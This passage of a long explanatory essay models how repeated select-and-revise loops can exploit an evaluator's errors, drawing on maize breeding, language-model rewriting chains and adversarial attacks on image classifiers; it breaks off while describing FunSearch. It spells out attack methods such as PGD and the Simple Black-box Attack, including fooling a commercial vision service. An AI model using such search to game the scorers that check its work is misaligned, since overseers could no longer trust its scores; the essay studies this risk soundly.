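The program that solved the 100-bit string never lost earlier progress, because each flip left the other 99 bits alone. When people and language models revise one part of a text, they can undo earlier changes to another. Ana, for example, may put a beach back while she adds a chapel. The loop's progress depends on how much of the last survivor each revision keeps and how much new variation it gives Rita to choose from.

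### A model of restoring pull

The following model is an invented illustration, not one that anybody has fitted to a real generator. Let *x* be the score of the current draft, measured in standard deviations of Ana's normal output. A typical week of hers has *x* = 0, and about one in 44 of her first drafts would score above 2. A revision of a draft with score *x* has the score

ρ*x* + √(1 − ρ²) · *z*,

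where *z* is a fresh random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the draft's unusualness that a revision keeps on average. At ρ = 0 Ana ignores the old draft and starts again. At ρ = 0.9 a draft that scores 3 produces revisions that average 2.7, so the restoring pull costs 0.3 per round. The factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the spread of scores at 1 if nobody selects, so Ana could revise forever without Rita and her usual mix of weeks would stay the same. Any lasting rise in the score is therefore due to selection.

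Now let Rita keep the better of two revisions each round. Both start from the same ρ*x* and differ only in *z*, and the larger of two such draws averages 1/√π, or 0.564. A round therefore takes the average score from *x* to ρ*x* + 0.564 · √(1 − ρ²). The climb ends when the pull takes away as much as selection adds, which happens at

*x* = 0.564 · √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

| ρ | Average gain in the first round | Rounds to get 99% of the way | Score where the loop settles | Independent drafts needed for the same score |
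|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 44 | 2.5 | about 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 460 | 8.0 | about 10^15 |
| 0.999 | 0.025 | 4,600 | 25 | about 10^140 |

With smaller edits, the loop climbs more slowly but can end much farther out. An edit with a tenth of the pull still has about a third of the gain per round, so the point where gain and pull balance moves outward. The loop with smaller edits (ρ = 0.99) is behind the one with larger edits (ρ = 0.9) for the first 35 rounds and ahead after that. Someone who tested both for only twenty rounds would wrongly conclude that the smaller edits were safer.

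The number of revisions per round has less effect than ρ. Using a thousand revisions per round instead of two changes 0.564 to 3.24, which multiplies the final score by 5.7 at any ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies it by 14 with only two revisions per round.

The pull also wastes selection, because later revisions undo much of what earlier rounds gained. Each round of two applies 0.193 nats, so 460 rounds apply 89 nats, but at ρ = 0.99 the distribution of final scores is only about 32 nats away from Ana's normal one.

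This all assumes that Ana discards the old draft even if both revisions are worse. Most search programs would keep it. If Ana does the same whenever neither revision beats the old draft, the score can't fall and the balance point disappears. The pull then makes improvements rarer instead. At ρ = 0.99 and a score of 8, at least one of the two revisions beats the old draft in about half of rounds. At a score of 28, that happens in about one round in 22, and at 42, in one round in 370. The loop reaches 14 after roughly 300 rounds, 28 after 2,500 and 42 after 40,000. For fresh drafts (ρ = 0), keeping the old one turns the loop into best-of-*n* over every draft Ana has written.

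A score of 42 should not be taken literally, because the model is built on the assumptions that the bell curve continues forever and that there is always a slightly better week to find. A real week in Portugal has limited time, which limits how much it can be improved.

### Ways for a climb to fail

Suppose Ana's best draft is a week based in Lisbon, but a week based in Porto would be better. Swapping one Lisbon afternoon for one in Porto adds hours on a train, so Rita marks it down, and she marks down every other single swap too. The Lisbon week is a *local optimum*. Only an edit that moves the hotel and most of the afternoons at once would reach the better Porto week, and a generator that makes small edits almost never proposes one. This is a drawback of a ρ close to 1, and the model omits it by assuming a smooth slope.

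Local optima may be less common than they seem, since a plan with many adjustable parts can be stuck in most directions and still be improved in one. *Local Minima, Saddle Points, and Plateaus* suggests that many apparent dead ends could be saddle points of this kind, where the fix becomes visible only once the loop gets there. It names plateaus as a separate danger. On a plateau, nearly every change leaves the score the same, so selection has no differences to act on and the loop wanders. In the extreme case of a flat landscape with one hidden peak, the loop finds the peak no faster than random search.

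Simulated annealing starts a search with large random changes and gradually reduces the randomness, which gets the search over small bumps. In the discussion of his essay *Everyday Lessons from High Dimensional Optimization*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued that the method still needs a landscape shaped roughly like a large bowl, and that it doesn't help if the best points are narrow, deep wells surrounded by hills.

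The essay is about how much effort a searcher wastes by not knowing which way to go. On a slope in *n* dimensions, only one direction leads straight downhill. A searcher who tries one step along each axis in turn takes *n* steps, of which one is useful, so in a thousand dimensions about 99.9% of the effort is wasted. A reader pointed out that about half of all small steps in random directions go down, however many dimensions there are. Wentworth agreed but replied that progress depends on how far down they go. In a thousand dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√1000, or 3% of its length, along the useful direction.

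Whether the loss is 1/*n* or 1/√*n* depends on what limits the search. A bacterium is limited by the distance it swims, so it does well to move in many dimensions at once. For a bridge designer, the limit is the number of designs tested, and there is no natural way to compare a change in strut thickness with a change in bolt spacing. Wentworth regards 1/*n* as the normal case for real problems. A designer who changed parts at random might change hundreds of sound struts before reaching the one that fails, so people break a bridge into parts and reason about each.

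Neither rate does much to limit a computer. When *n* is a thousand, a slowdown in proportion to *n* turns a hundred rounds into a hundred thousand. That would be a nuisance for an engineer, but a program with a fast evaluator can run them in an afternoon. The slowdown also applies only to blind changes. A generator that has a good model of bridges will propose changes to the weak strut, and one that has a good model of Rita's preferences will propose sea views.

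Noise in the scores limits the climb more severely. Suppose each of Rita's marks includes a fresh random error, perhaps from her mood, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, two revisions of the same draft typically differ by much less than that, so Rita picks the better one only slightly more often than chance. The average gain per round drops from 0.08 to 0.022, and the loop that discards old drafts settles at 2.2 instead of 8.0. Making the edits smaller hardly helps, because in this model no ρ can bring the final score above 1.13 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging a hundred marks for each revision would cut the noise to 0.05 and raise the final score to 7.5. A human judge won't mark the same itinerary a hundred times, but a program may do so for almost nothing.

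Keeping the old draft creates a different problem if its score was high by luck. Suppose Rita once gave a middling week nine out of ten because she had just had good news. If Ana writes down the nine and never asks again, she will spend months rejecting better weeks that Rita accurately scores at eight. The loop stalls on a middling week whose recorded score is too high.

### Value and error

So far *x* has been the score. Whether a high score is good depends on how much of it is true value and how much is error. Selection raises both parts if revisions vary in both. If the two vary independently, and the restoring pull is the same for each, they share the gain in proportion to their variances. For example, suppose differences in true value account for four fifths of the variance in score between revisions, and persistent errors for one fifth. Then a score of 8.0 consists of 6.4 points of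 value and 1.6 of error. Rita overrates the week badly by the standards of first drafts, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. But the week is also far better than any first draft Ana would write, and the parents are delighted with it.

Revisions that score higher must be worse on average for the loop to do harm; a large error alone isn't enough. A clifftop chapel might add one point for the view, which Rita and the parents both enjoy, and subtract three for the stairs, which Rita doesn't notice. The swap raises her mark by one and lowers the real value of the week by two. If most of the available higher-scoring revisions are like this, each round tends to do damage. If only a few are, the loop mixes them with real improvements, and the result depends on the proportions.

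The share of score gains that reflect real improvement may fall as the rounds continue. The first rounds probably remove obvious faults, such as a museum visit planned for a day the museum is closed. Once few real improvements remain, differences in score between revisions are more likely to come from scoring error. A loop can therefore improve a plan for fifty rounds and then make it worse over the next five hundred, while the score rises throughout.

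An error must also grow gradually with small edits for the rounds to compound it. If Rita adds two points to every week by the sea, and all of Ana's drafts are by the sea, the error is large but never affects which draft wins. The error over the stairs grows a little with each chapel that Ana adds, so the rounds can compound it. But small edits can't lead her to a single, absurdly overrated itinerary if similar itineraries get ordinary marks. An evaluator with a few absurd errors in remote places, the kind that worried Armstrong and Turner most, may therefore be safer against a refinement loop than one with a slight bias that grows steadily.

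### A century of maize

Breeders have run a refinement loop on maize for more than a hundred rounds. C. G. Hopkins began the experiment at the University of Illinois in 1896, selecting for the oil and protein in the kernels. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (Moose, Dudley and Rocheford, 2004) calls it the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. Dudley, who helped run the experiment, reviews the results in *From Means to QTL* (2007). All the lines come from one variety, Burr's White. For each of four lines (high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein), the breeders analysed the ears every generation and used about one in five as parents for the next, most recently 12 out of 60. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations for high oil and 105 for high protein.

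The founding maize contained 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. After 100 generations, the high and low oil lines had 20% and 1% oil, and the high and low protein lines had 32% and 4% protein. When Dudley's predecessors compared the lines at generation 61, no one had found unselected maize with values like these. The two oil lines already differed by 34 standard deviations of the founding population, where one standard deviation was about 0.4 percentage points of oil. By that measure, 20% oil is nearly 40 standard deviations above the founders' average. A line using 60 ears a year would use about six thousand in a century, and the best of six thousand founding ears would have been less than four standard deviations above that average.

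Small steps from ordinary material, with a breadth of about five, therefore led far outside the starting range. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil and that none accounted for more than 2% of it. By one estimate that Dudley cites, the lines differed in 69 equally important factors for oil, and the high-oil variant of each had a frequency of about 22% in Burr's White. On that estimate, about one pollen grain in 10^45 would have carried all 69 high-oil variants. Selection brought together variants that were each common on their own, much as the loop assembled the 100 right bits.

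The lines had no noticeable pull back toward their 1896 levels. The high-oil line gained an average of 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 over generations 59 to 100. If a constant pull had caused the entire slowdown, ρ would be about 0.996. The early figure is uncertain by ±0.07, so the data are also consistent with no pull.

The children of selected plants do fall back, but toward the average of their parents' generation, which selection has already moved. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the standard rule, the breeder's equation:

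response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and heritability is the share of this lead that their offspring inherit. In the high-oil line, offspring inherited 0.50 of the lead over the first nine generations but only 0.08 over generations 59 to 88, so by then most of what made an ear score well was luck or growing conditions. The line kept gaining despite these noisy scores because the ears had also become more varied in oil content, which let the chosen ears exceed the average by more. Dividing the gains by the inherited shares gives a lead of roughly 0.4 percentage points at the start and 2 later on.

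Dudley discusses several sources of this continuing variation. New mutations may have contributed. In the high-protein line, adding nitrogen fertiliser from generation 53 nearly doubled the gain per generation, presumably because it let variants for high protein show their effect. Genes also interact. In broiler chickens, one gene region had a major effect in one genetic background and none in another. When selection changes the background, variants that made no difference before can become useful. This bears on the repetition objection because the survivors of early rounds change what later rounds can find.

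The low-oil and low-protein lines stalled, and neither made progress after generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the limits of measurement for oil and of physiology for protein. A textbook figure from Macmillan adds that oil had fallen so close to zero that nobody could measure it accurately, and the selection ended. The breeders could no longer tell one low-oil candidate from another. The lines still had variation to select from after 48 generations. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection at that point, three of the four lines responded within two generations, and the low-oil line eventually did too.

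Unselected traits also changed. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil line, oil rose from 16% to 22% of the kernel and starch fell from 44% to 34%. The chemical analysis measured oil without systematic error throughout, but anyone who also wanted starch would not have learned of its decline from the oil measurements.

The maize breeders kept a dozen ears and let the plants cross, so improvements that arose in different plants could end up in one. Ana's loop keeps only one draft each round, so improvements have to arise one after another. Genes also pass to the next generation almost unchanged, while a person or a language model rewrites the whole draft and can lose any part of it.

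### Rewriting without a score

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring ρ for language models. They gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Nobody selected among the outputs. For each text they measured toxicity (how rude or hateful it was), positivity, difficulty and length.

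Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after fifty steps from its value in the original. A slope of 1 means the chain fully preserves differences between texts, while a slope of 0 means every chain ends at the same value on average. They call the value toward which the chains move the *attractor*, and they define its strength as 1 minus the slope. They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property.

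The slope covers fifty rewrites, so it corresponds to ρ^50, not ρ. An attractor can therefore look strong over fifty rewrites even if the pull per rewrite is weak. The following conversions, which use the restoring-pull model, show this.

| Starting difference left after 50 rewrites | ρ for one rewrite | Where better-of-two selection would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.986 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 0.955 | 3.7 |
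| 1% | 0.912 | 2.6 |

Even a chain that erases 99% of the original difference leaves considerable room for selection if the loss is spread evenly over the fifty steps, but often it is not. Toxicity dropped almost to zero within a few steps, so its ρ must be lower than an estimate from the fifty-step slope alone. The scores in the last column are also in standard deviations of the model's own settled output, so if nearly all of that output is polite, a text 2.6 standard deviations ruder than average may still be civil.

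The instructions made a large difference. One starting text was a furious message from a veteran to someone who had accused him of lying. Fifty rounds of "continue" with GPT-3.5 ended in a tender farewell to a dead friend, while after fifty rounds of "rephrase" the writer was still ending the friendship, in calmer words. Overall, continuing had the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest. To test whether freedom to change the text explained this, Perez and colleagues asked one language model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Smaller changes meant weaker attractors for every property except length. This agrees with the model's assumption that smaller edits have a ρ closer to 1.

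The pull also differed between properties: it was strongest for toxicity and tended to be weakest for length. An evaluator that wrongly favoured rude texts would therefore be hard to exploit through repeated rewriting, because the rewrites would keep removing the rudeness. There would be less protection if the evaluator wrongly favoured long texts. The first rewrite was not always a good guide to the results of later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one step, but Llama-3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

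The restoring-pull model also needs a steady supply of fresh variation, the *z* in the formula, and language models are worse at providing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds earlier. The cycle persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, the model or the amount of randomness. But each round also involved selection, because the researchers generated ten paraphrases and continued with the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours typical wording. The cycle weakened when they instead picked the least probable of several samples, so even a crude selection rule could work against the pull, although the texts also drifted further from the original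 meaning.

Part of the repetition comes from how the model picks its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences fifty times. When a model always took the most probable next token, it typically fell into a loop within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When a model instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, it kept producing new sentences for much longer. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred exactly within fifty rounds, though individual sentences in them often did.

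In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran the longest of these chains, using programs instead of prose. A language model changed a short program for a simulated robot 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid change. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction, each with three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures. Replacing random parts of the program without a language model produced about 143 structures on average, so the programming language allowed much more variety than the model usually produced.

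The wording of the instruction affected how varied the edits were, which complicates the lesson about small edits. The model produced about 140 different structures per chain when asked for "exploratory modifications", but an average of only 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". With the second wording, most chains spent all 300 steps swapping details, such as left and right, within a single template. These small edits kept repeating, whereas in the restoring-pull model a ρ near 1 has a long reach only because each small edit adds something new.

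Not all language models have this weakness. With the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, the maximum possible, and up to 225 different structures. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. They ran only one chain per model and instruction, in a tiny programming language, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. But anyone who relies on a generator's repetitiveness for safety would have to check it again for every new model and prompt.

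Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would take a model beyond its usual structures. In all of these experiments, each new version replaced the old one, so the chain could not preserve an unusual text or program once it appeared. A loop that keeps the best candidate so far can preserve an improvement indefinitely, so the model needs to propose it only once.

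## What do step-by-step attacks on image classifiers show?

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of repeated selection than rewritten texts do. Changing one pixel leaves the others unchanged, so nothing pulls the image back towards how it was, and a person can usually see at once whether the classifier has made a mistake. A classifier gives each image a probability for every possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An attacker can treat one of these probabilities as a score and keep editing the image to raise or lower it. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade.

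### One large step or many small ones

An attacker with access to the inside of a classifier can calculate its *gradient*. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *L*(*x*, *y*) the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's probability for *y* falls. The attacked image is

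*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The attack therefore moves every colour value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In one example, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too slight for a person to see, it labelled the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

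Each pixel has only a small effect in this attack, but the effects add up. If an image has *n* colour values and a typical one affects the output with weight *m*, the attack's changes of size ε shift the output by about ε · *m* · *n*. With thousands of colour values, that shift can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel.

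The many-step version, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))].

The step size is α. The operation Π moves any colour value that is now more than ε from its original level back to a distance of ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

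In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers trained one network on ordinary photographs, one on photographs altered by the one-step attack, and one on photographs altered by PGD.

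| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Under the one-step attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network with ordinary training still got about a third of the photographs right under the one-step attack, but almost none under PGD. Both attacks had to stay within 8 levels of the original, but PGD could revise its changes at each step. This helped because a change that raises the loss at the start may lower it once the rest of the image has changed.

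After a few steps, PGD gains little from taking more. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, all the runs ended with similar losses. In training, they used 7 steps of 2 levels each, which could have moved a colour value by 14 levels if Π had not held it at 8. So the limit on total distance contained the attack, not the small step size. Ana has no such limit, and she could eventually replace every afternoon of the week. The levelling-off under PGD is therefore no evidence that her loop would level off too.

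### Safe for one step, helpless after several

The network trained against the one-step attack was 95.1% accurate under that attack and 0% accurate under PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported a similar gap on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its one-step attack pushed each photograph toward the label that the classifier thought least likely. A network trained against this attack had about 74% accuracy under it, compared with almost 78% on unaltered photographs. Repeating the attack in steps that changed each colour value by one level cut accuracy to 29.1% when the total change could reach 2 levels, and to 1.5% when it could reach 16 levels in about 20 steps. A repeated attack that only pushed away from the correct label did less damage and left accuracy at 23–30%.

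In the table, the one-step-trained network did better on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to *label leaking*. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its changes, and the changes are so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from them. They found no such effect with repeated attacks, probably because the results are more varied.

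Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the collapse *catastrophic overfitting*. The network they trained against a one-step attack had 85% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. The collapse came suddenly during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which it came at around the 13th pass through the training photographs. Accuracy under a ten-step attack plunged while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped, so anyone who monitored only the one-step attack would have concluded that the network had become much safer.

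According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network learns to change its gradient so that an attack's first step no longer leads toward adversarial images, although such images still exist close to the original.

Wong and colleagues also found a simple fix, which was to start the one-step attack used in training from a random point within the permitted range. This raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from zero to 44%, and slightly longer steps raised it to 46%. That is about as high as Mądry and colleagues achieved by training against PGD itself, with a fraction of the computation. But when they made the training step twice as long as the distance limit, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. So an evaluator can withstand long searches even if it was trained without them, but only a test with long searches will show whether it does. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training,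 still includes plain one-step training as a baseline to check whether newer methods avoid the collapse in accuracy.

A breadth-based safety argument has the same weakness, since it also relies on how the evaluator performs in a single round. But the collapse is an extreme case, because these networks had been trained against the same test they passed. The weakness of the network with ordinary training was easier to detect, since even the one-step attack fooled it about two thirds of the time.

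### Two candidates at a time

Someone who only proposes plans and reads the marks has no gradient to follow. The Simple Black-box Attack, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, works under the same restriction. To make a classifier mislabel an image, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick at random a direction it has not tried before, such as the amount of red in one pixel.
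2. Add a fixed amount *s* in that direction and ask the classifier for its probability of the correct label.
3. If the probability has fallen, keep the change. If not, subtract *s* instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was.

The attack stops when the correct label is no longer the classifier's top prediction. Each round compares at most two new images with the one kept from the previous round, and uses about 1.5 queries on average. This is almost the same as Ana's loop, except that she always has three variations and doesn't pick her changes blindly.

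Guo and colleagues tried the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a standard network had classified correctly. It made the network mislabel 98.6% of them, with an average of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. Making the network give a particular wrong label, chosen at random for each photograph, took 7,899 queries on average and worked every time. When the attack added faint, broad waves of colour to the whole image instead of altering single pixels, it needed only 1,283 queries on average to produce any wrong label, and in one case just 36. The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, which labelled one altered photograph of camera equipment as a gun. Within 5,000 queries, it removed the service's top three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

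The repetition objection depends on there being a path of small changes that keep improving the score, and such paths were easy to find here. Either adding or subtracting lowered the probability of the correct label for 73% of the single-pixel directions and 98% of the broad waves. The average fall was nearly proportional to the size of the change. An attacker could therefore start almost anywhere and seldom run out of changes that helped.

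The directions are at right angles to one another, so *T* kept changes of size *s* move the image a total distance of √*T* · *s*. Guo and colleagues used *s* = 0.2, and successful single-pixel attacks moved the image 3.98 on average. That takes about 400 kept changes, out of roughly 150,000 colour values in the image, so the earlier example with 400 switches was about the size of a real attack. If the changes have equal and independent effects, making 400 of them at random typically has the net effect of about 20, because most cancel, while a loop that keeps only the helpful ones gets the effect of all 400.

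The same formula shows how step size matters when the total distance is limited to *D*. The attack can then keep *T* = *D*²/*s*² changes. If each change has an effect proportional to its size, their combined effect is proportional to *T* · *s* = *D*²/*s*. Halving the step size therefore quadruples the number of steps and doubles the combined effect, as long as there are enough untried directions. In this simple model, shrinking the steps for safety without lowering the distance limit makes the attack stronger, though slower.

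An evaluator that gives less information slows the search further. Some attacks use only the classifier's chosen label, not its probabilities. They start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually move it toward the original photograph. The three such attacks in Guo and colleagues' comparison needed between 30,000 and 123,000 queries on average, roughly 18 to 74 times as many as the Simple Black-box Attack. That many queries would be expensive for an attacker who pays for each one, but a planner with its own copy of the evaluator could run them easily.

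Attacks that don't use gradients can even work better than those that do. Mądry and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that PGD could hardly fool when they limited the overall size of the change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. They found it much more fragile under a 2,000-step attack that used no gradients, and suspected that training had left the network with gradients that were of little use to PGD. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes the Simple Black-box Attack as a strong baseline.

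The edits in these attacks are too small to change what the picture shows. After 400 of them, the picture still shows camera equipment and looks the same to a person, so any movement in the score is almost entirely error. In planning, edits can change the plan's true value, so some of Ana's gains in score can be real. The attacks are therefore good evidence that small edits can accumulate error, but a poor guide to how much of a planner's progress would be error.

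### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that score best. They did not start from photographs or limit how far an image could change. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring image so far for each label. In each round, it altered a stored image and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the stored image for any label, it replaced that image.

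In the first version, the program started with random pixels and altered them directly. Within 50 generations, every run against a classifier of handwritten digits had produced images that the classifier rated as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like television static to a person. With a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, confidence usually stopped rising at a low level. The median was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 labels reached 99% or more.

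The second version built each image from simple mathematical functions, which tend to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Its median confidence for the ImageNet labels was 88% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the first version. The classifier was the same, so the difference came from the kinds of change the program could propose. Most people would not have recognised these images either, though they often had a feature of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange shapes on blue.

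Many of the images repeated one feature over and over. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly. Each copy had added a little to the score, as each sea view adds to Rita's mark, and having far too many copies did not lower the score.

The website Picbreeder generates images from the same kinds of functions, but its visitors choose which images to develop further. Their choices led to pictures that people could name and that the ImageNet classifier often labelled in a similar way. So the same kind of generator can produce nonsense under one evaluator and recognisable pictures under another.

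Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the classifiers by retraining them with the fooling images labeled as a separate class. Even after many rounds of retraining, the program could still find new images that fooled the digit classifier.

The experiment shows that a score can rise to near certainty without a matching rise in quality. The fooling images were unrecognisable from the start, so the experiment leaves open whether selection would turn a good first candidate, such as a sensible plan for a week in Portugal, into a bad one.

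### Robustness in 2026

Classifiers have become harder to fool since these experiments. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the same limit of 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used, the best CIFAR-10 network is 75.28% accurate, up from 45.8% in 2017, and the test now combines four attacks. This network gets 93.6% of unaltered photographs right, so the attacks still turn about 18 correct answers in a hundred into wrong ones, using changes that a person would barely notice. The 98 networks in this test average 53% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the average is 47%. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, since the best ordinary networks get 99.5% of those in CIFAR-10 right.

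Without a limit on distance, the modern results look much like the fooling images of 2014. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and repeatedly followed the gradient until a classifier gave a chosen label a probability above 90%. They did this many times to estimate how many independent ways an image can vary without losing that confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Real photographs of one class vary in about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060. Since the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, a search guided only by the classifier's score has vastly more wrong images to find than right ones.

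They got a similar result with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise, they reached scores of at least 0.6.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks of differing robustness. The images that more robust networks accepted varied in fewer independent ways. Yet even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than a person would. The images from these searches began to resemble the right object only for the few classes where that range had shrunk the most. Training against attacks has therefore reduced the errors that repeated search can exploit, but many remain.

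### Searching only among natural-looking images

Defenders of narrow search can object that no sensible generator would propose pixel noise. The participant in the earlier debate who trusted a good face generator held this view. Testing it against a stronger search requires an attack limited to pictures that a generator trained on real images can produce.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers of digits, house numbers and faces. Their generator makes a picture from a class, such as "3", and a list of random numbers called the *code*. The attack starts from a random code and adjusts it step by step until the target classifier gives a wrong answer. A penalty applies if the code moves too far from its starting point, and a second classifier checks that the picture still shows the intended class. Five people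 then labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success only if most of them chose the intended class.

Song and colleagues first attacked two digit classifiers that came with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. For the stronger one, the guarantee was that such changes could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. They produced pictures that it always misclassified, yet people still saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them (86.6% for the other classifier). The guarantees still held, because they covered only small changes to existing pictures, not new ones. PGD fooled networks trained against it on 10% of digits, 60% of house numbers and 21% of faces, while the search through the generator's pictures succeeded against such networks in 84–91% of attempts.

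The results partly support the participant who trusted the face generator. Most of the pictures still showed what they were meant to show, so the generator did prevent the search from ending in static. But people recognised only about half of the pictures of the digit 1. When people saw an attack picture beside a real one, they picked out the artificial one 77–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator also did not stop the classifier from misjudging the pictures. For a planner, the equivalent would be an itinerary that anyone would accept as a normal week in Portugal but that Rita marks quite wrongly.

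Most of the errors were also specific to one classifier. Song and colleagues took pictures that had fooled one digit classifier and tested five others on them. Those five classified 77–95% of the pictures correctly.

### How much carries over to plans

The image experiments most strongly support the premise that errors persist between rounds. An ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same score each time, so a change that exploits an error keeps its advantage. This applies to any fixed program that scores candidates, but less well to a judge like Rita, whose marks vary with her mood.

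The Simple Black-box Attack is the best evidence that a path of small, improving changes exists, because it considers few options at each step and lacks inside knowledge, as a cautious planner would. The fooling images show that such a path isn't guaranteed, since most ImageNet runs stalled when the program altered pixels directly. PGD confirms that a series of small steps can succeed where one large step fails, but it uses gradients, so it is a poor model of a planner that only samples.

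None of the experiments tests whether selection can build up changes faster than a generator tends to undo them. Pixels stay as the attacker leaves them. Even in Song and colleagues' attack, the penalty takes effect only when the search moves too far from its starting code.

A closer test would combine the two approaches, with a generator proposing a few natural-looking revisions at a time and a classifier scoring them, without using gradients. There is some reason to expect this to work, because the code a generator turns into an image usually contains far fewer numbers than the image has colour values, and a blind search needs fewer tries when there are fewer directions to explore. But a person revising a plan chooses each change based on what they understand about the plan, not at random, which could make harmful changes either much rarer than in these attacks or much easier to find.

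## How far do a language model's edits travel when a program scores them?

Since 2023, researchers have been running a similar test with computer programs instead of pictures. A language model edits a program, an automatic check runs and scores the new version, and high-scoring versions become the starting material for further edits. The model learned to program from human code, so its edits mostly resemble what a human programmer would try.

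### One round of the loop

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, became known for its result on the *cap set problem*. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The task is to collect as many of these lists as possible without including any three that, in each position, either all agree or all differ. According to Google DeepMind, the largest known collection before FunSearch had 496 lists.

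The model doesn't write the collection itself. It writes a short function that gives each list a priority, and a round goes like this:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its store and puts them in a prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
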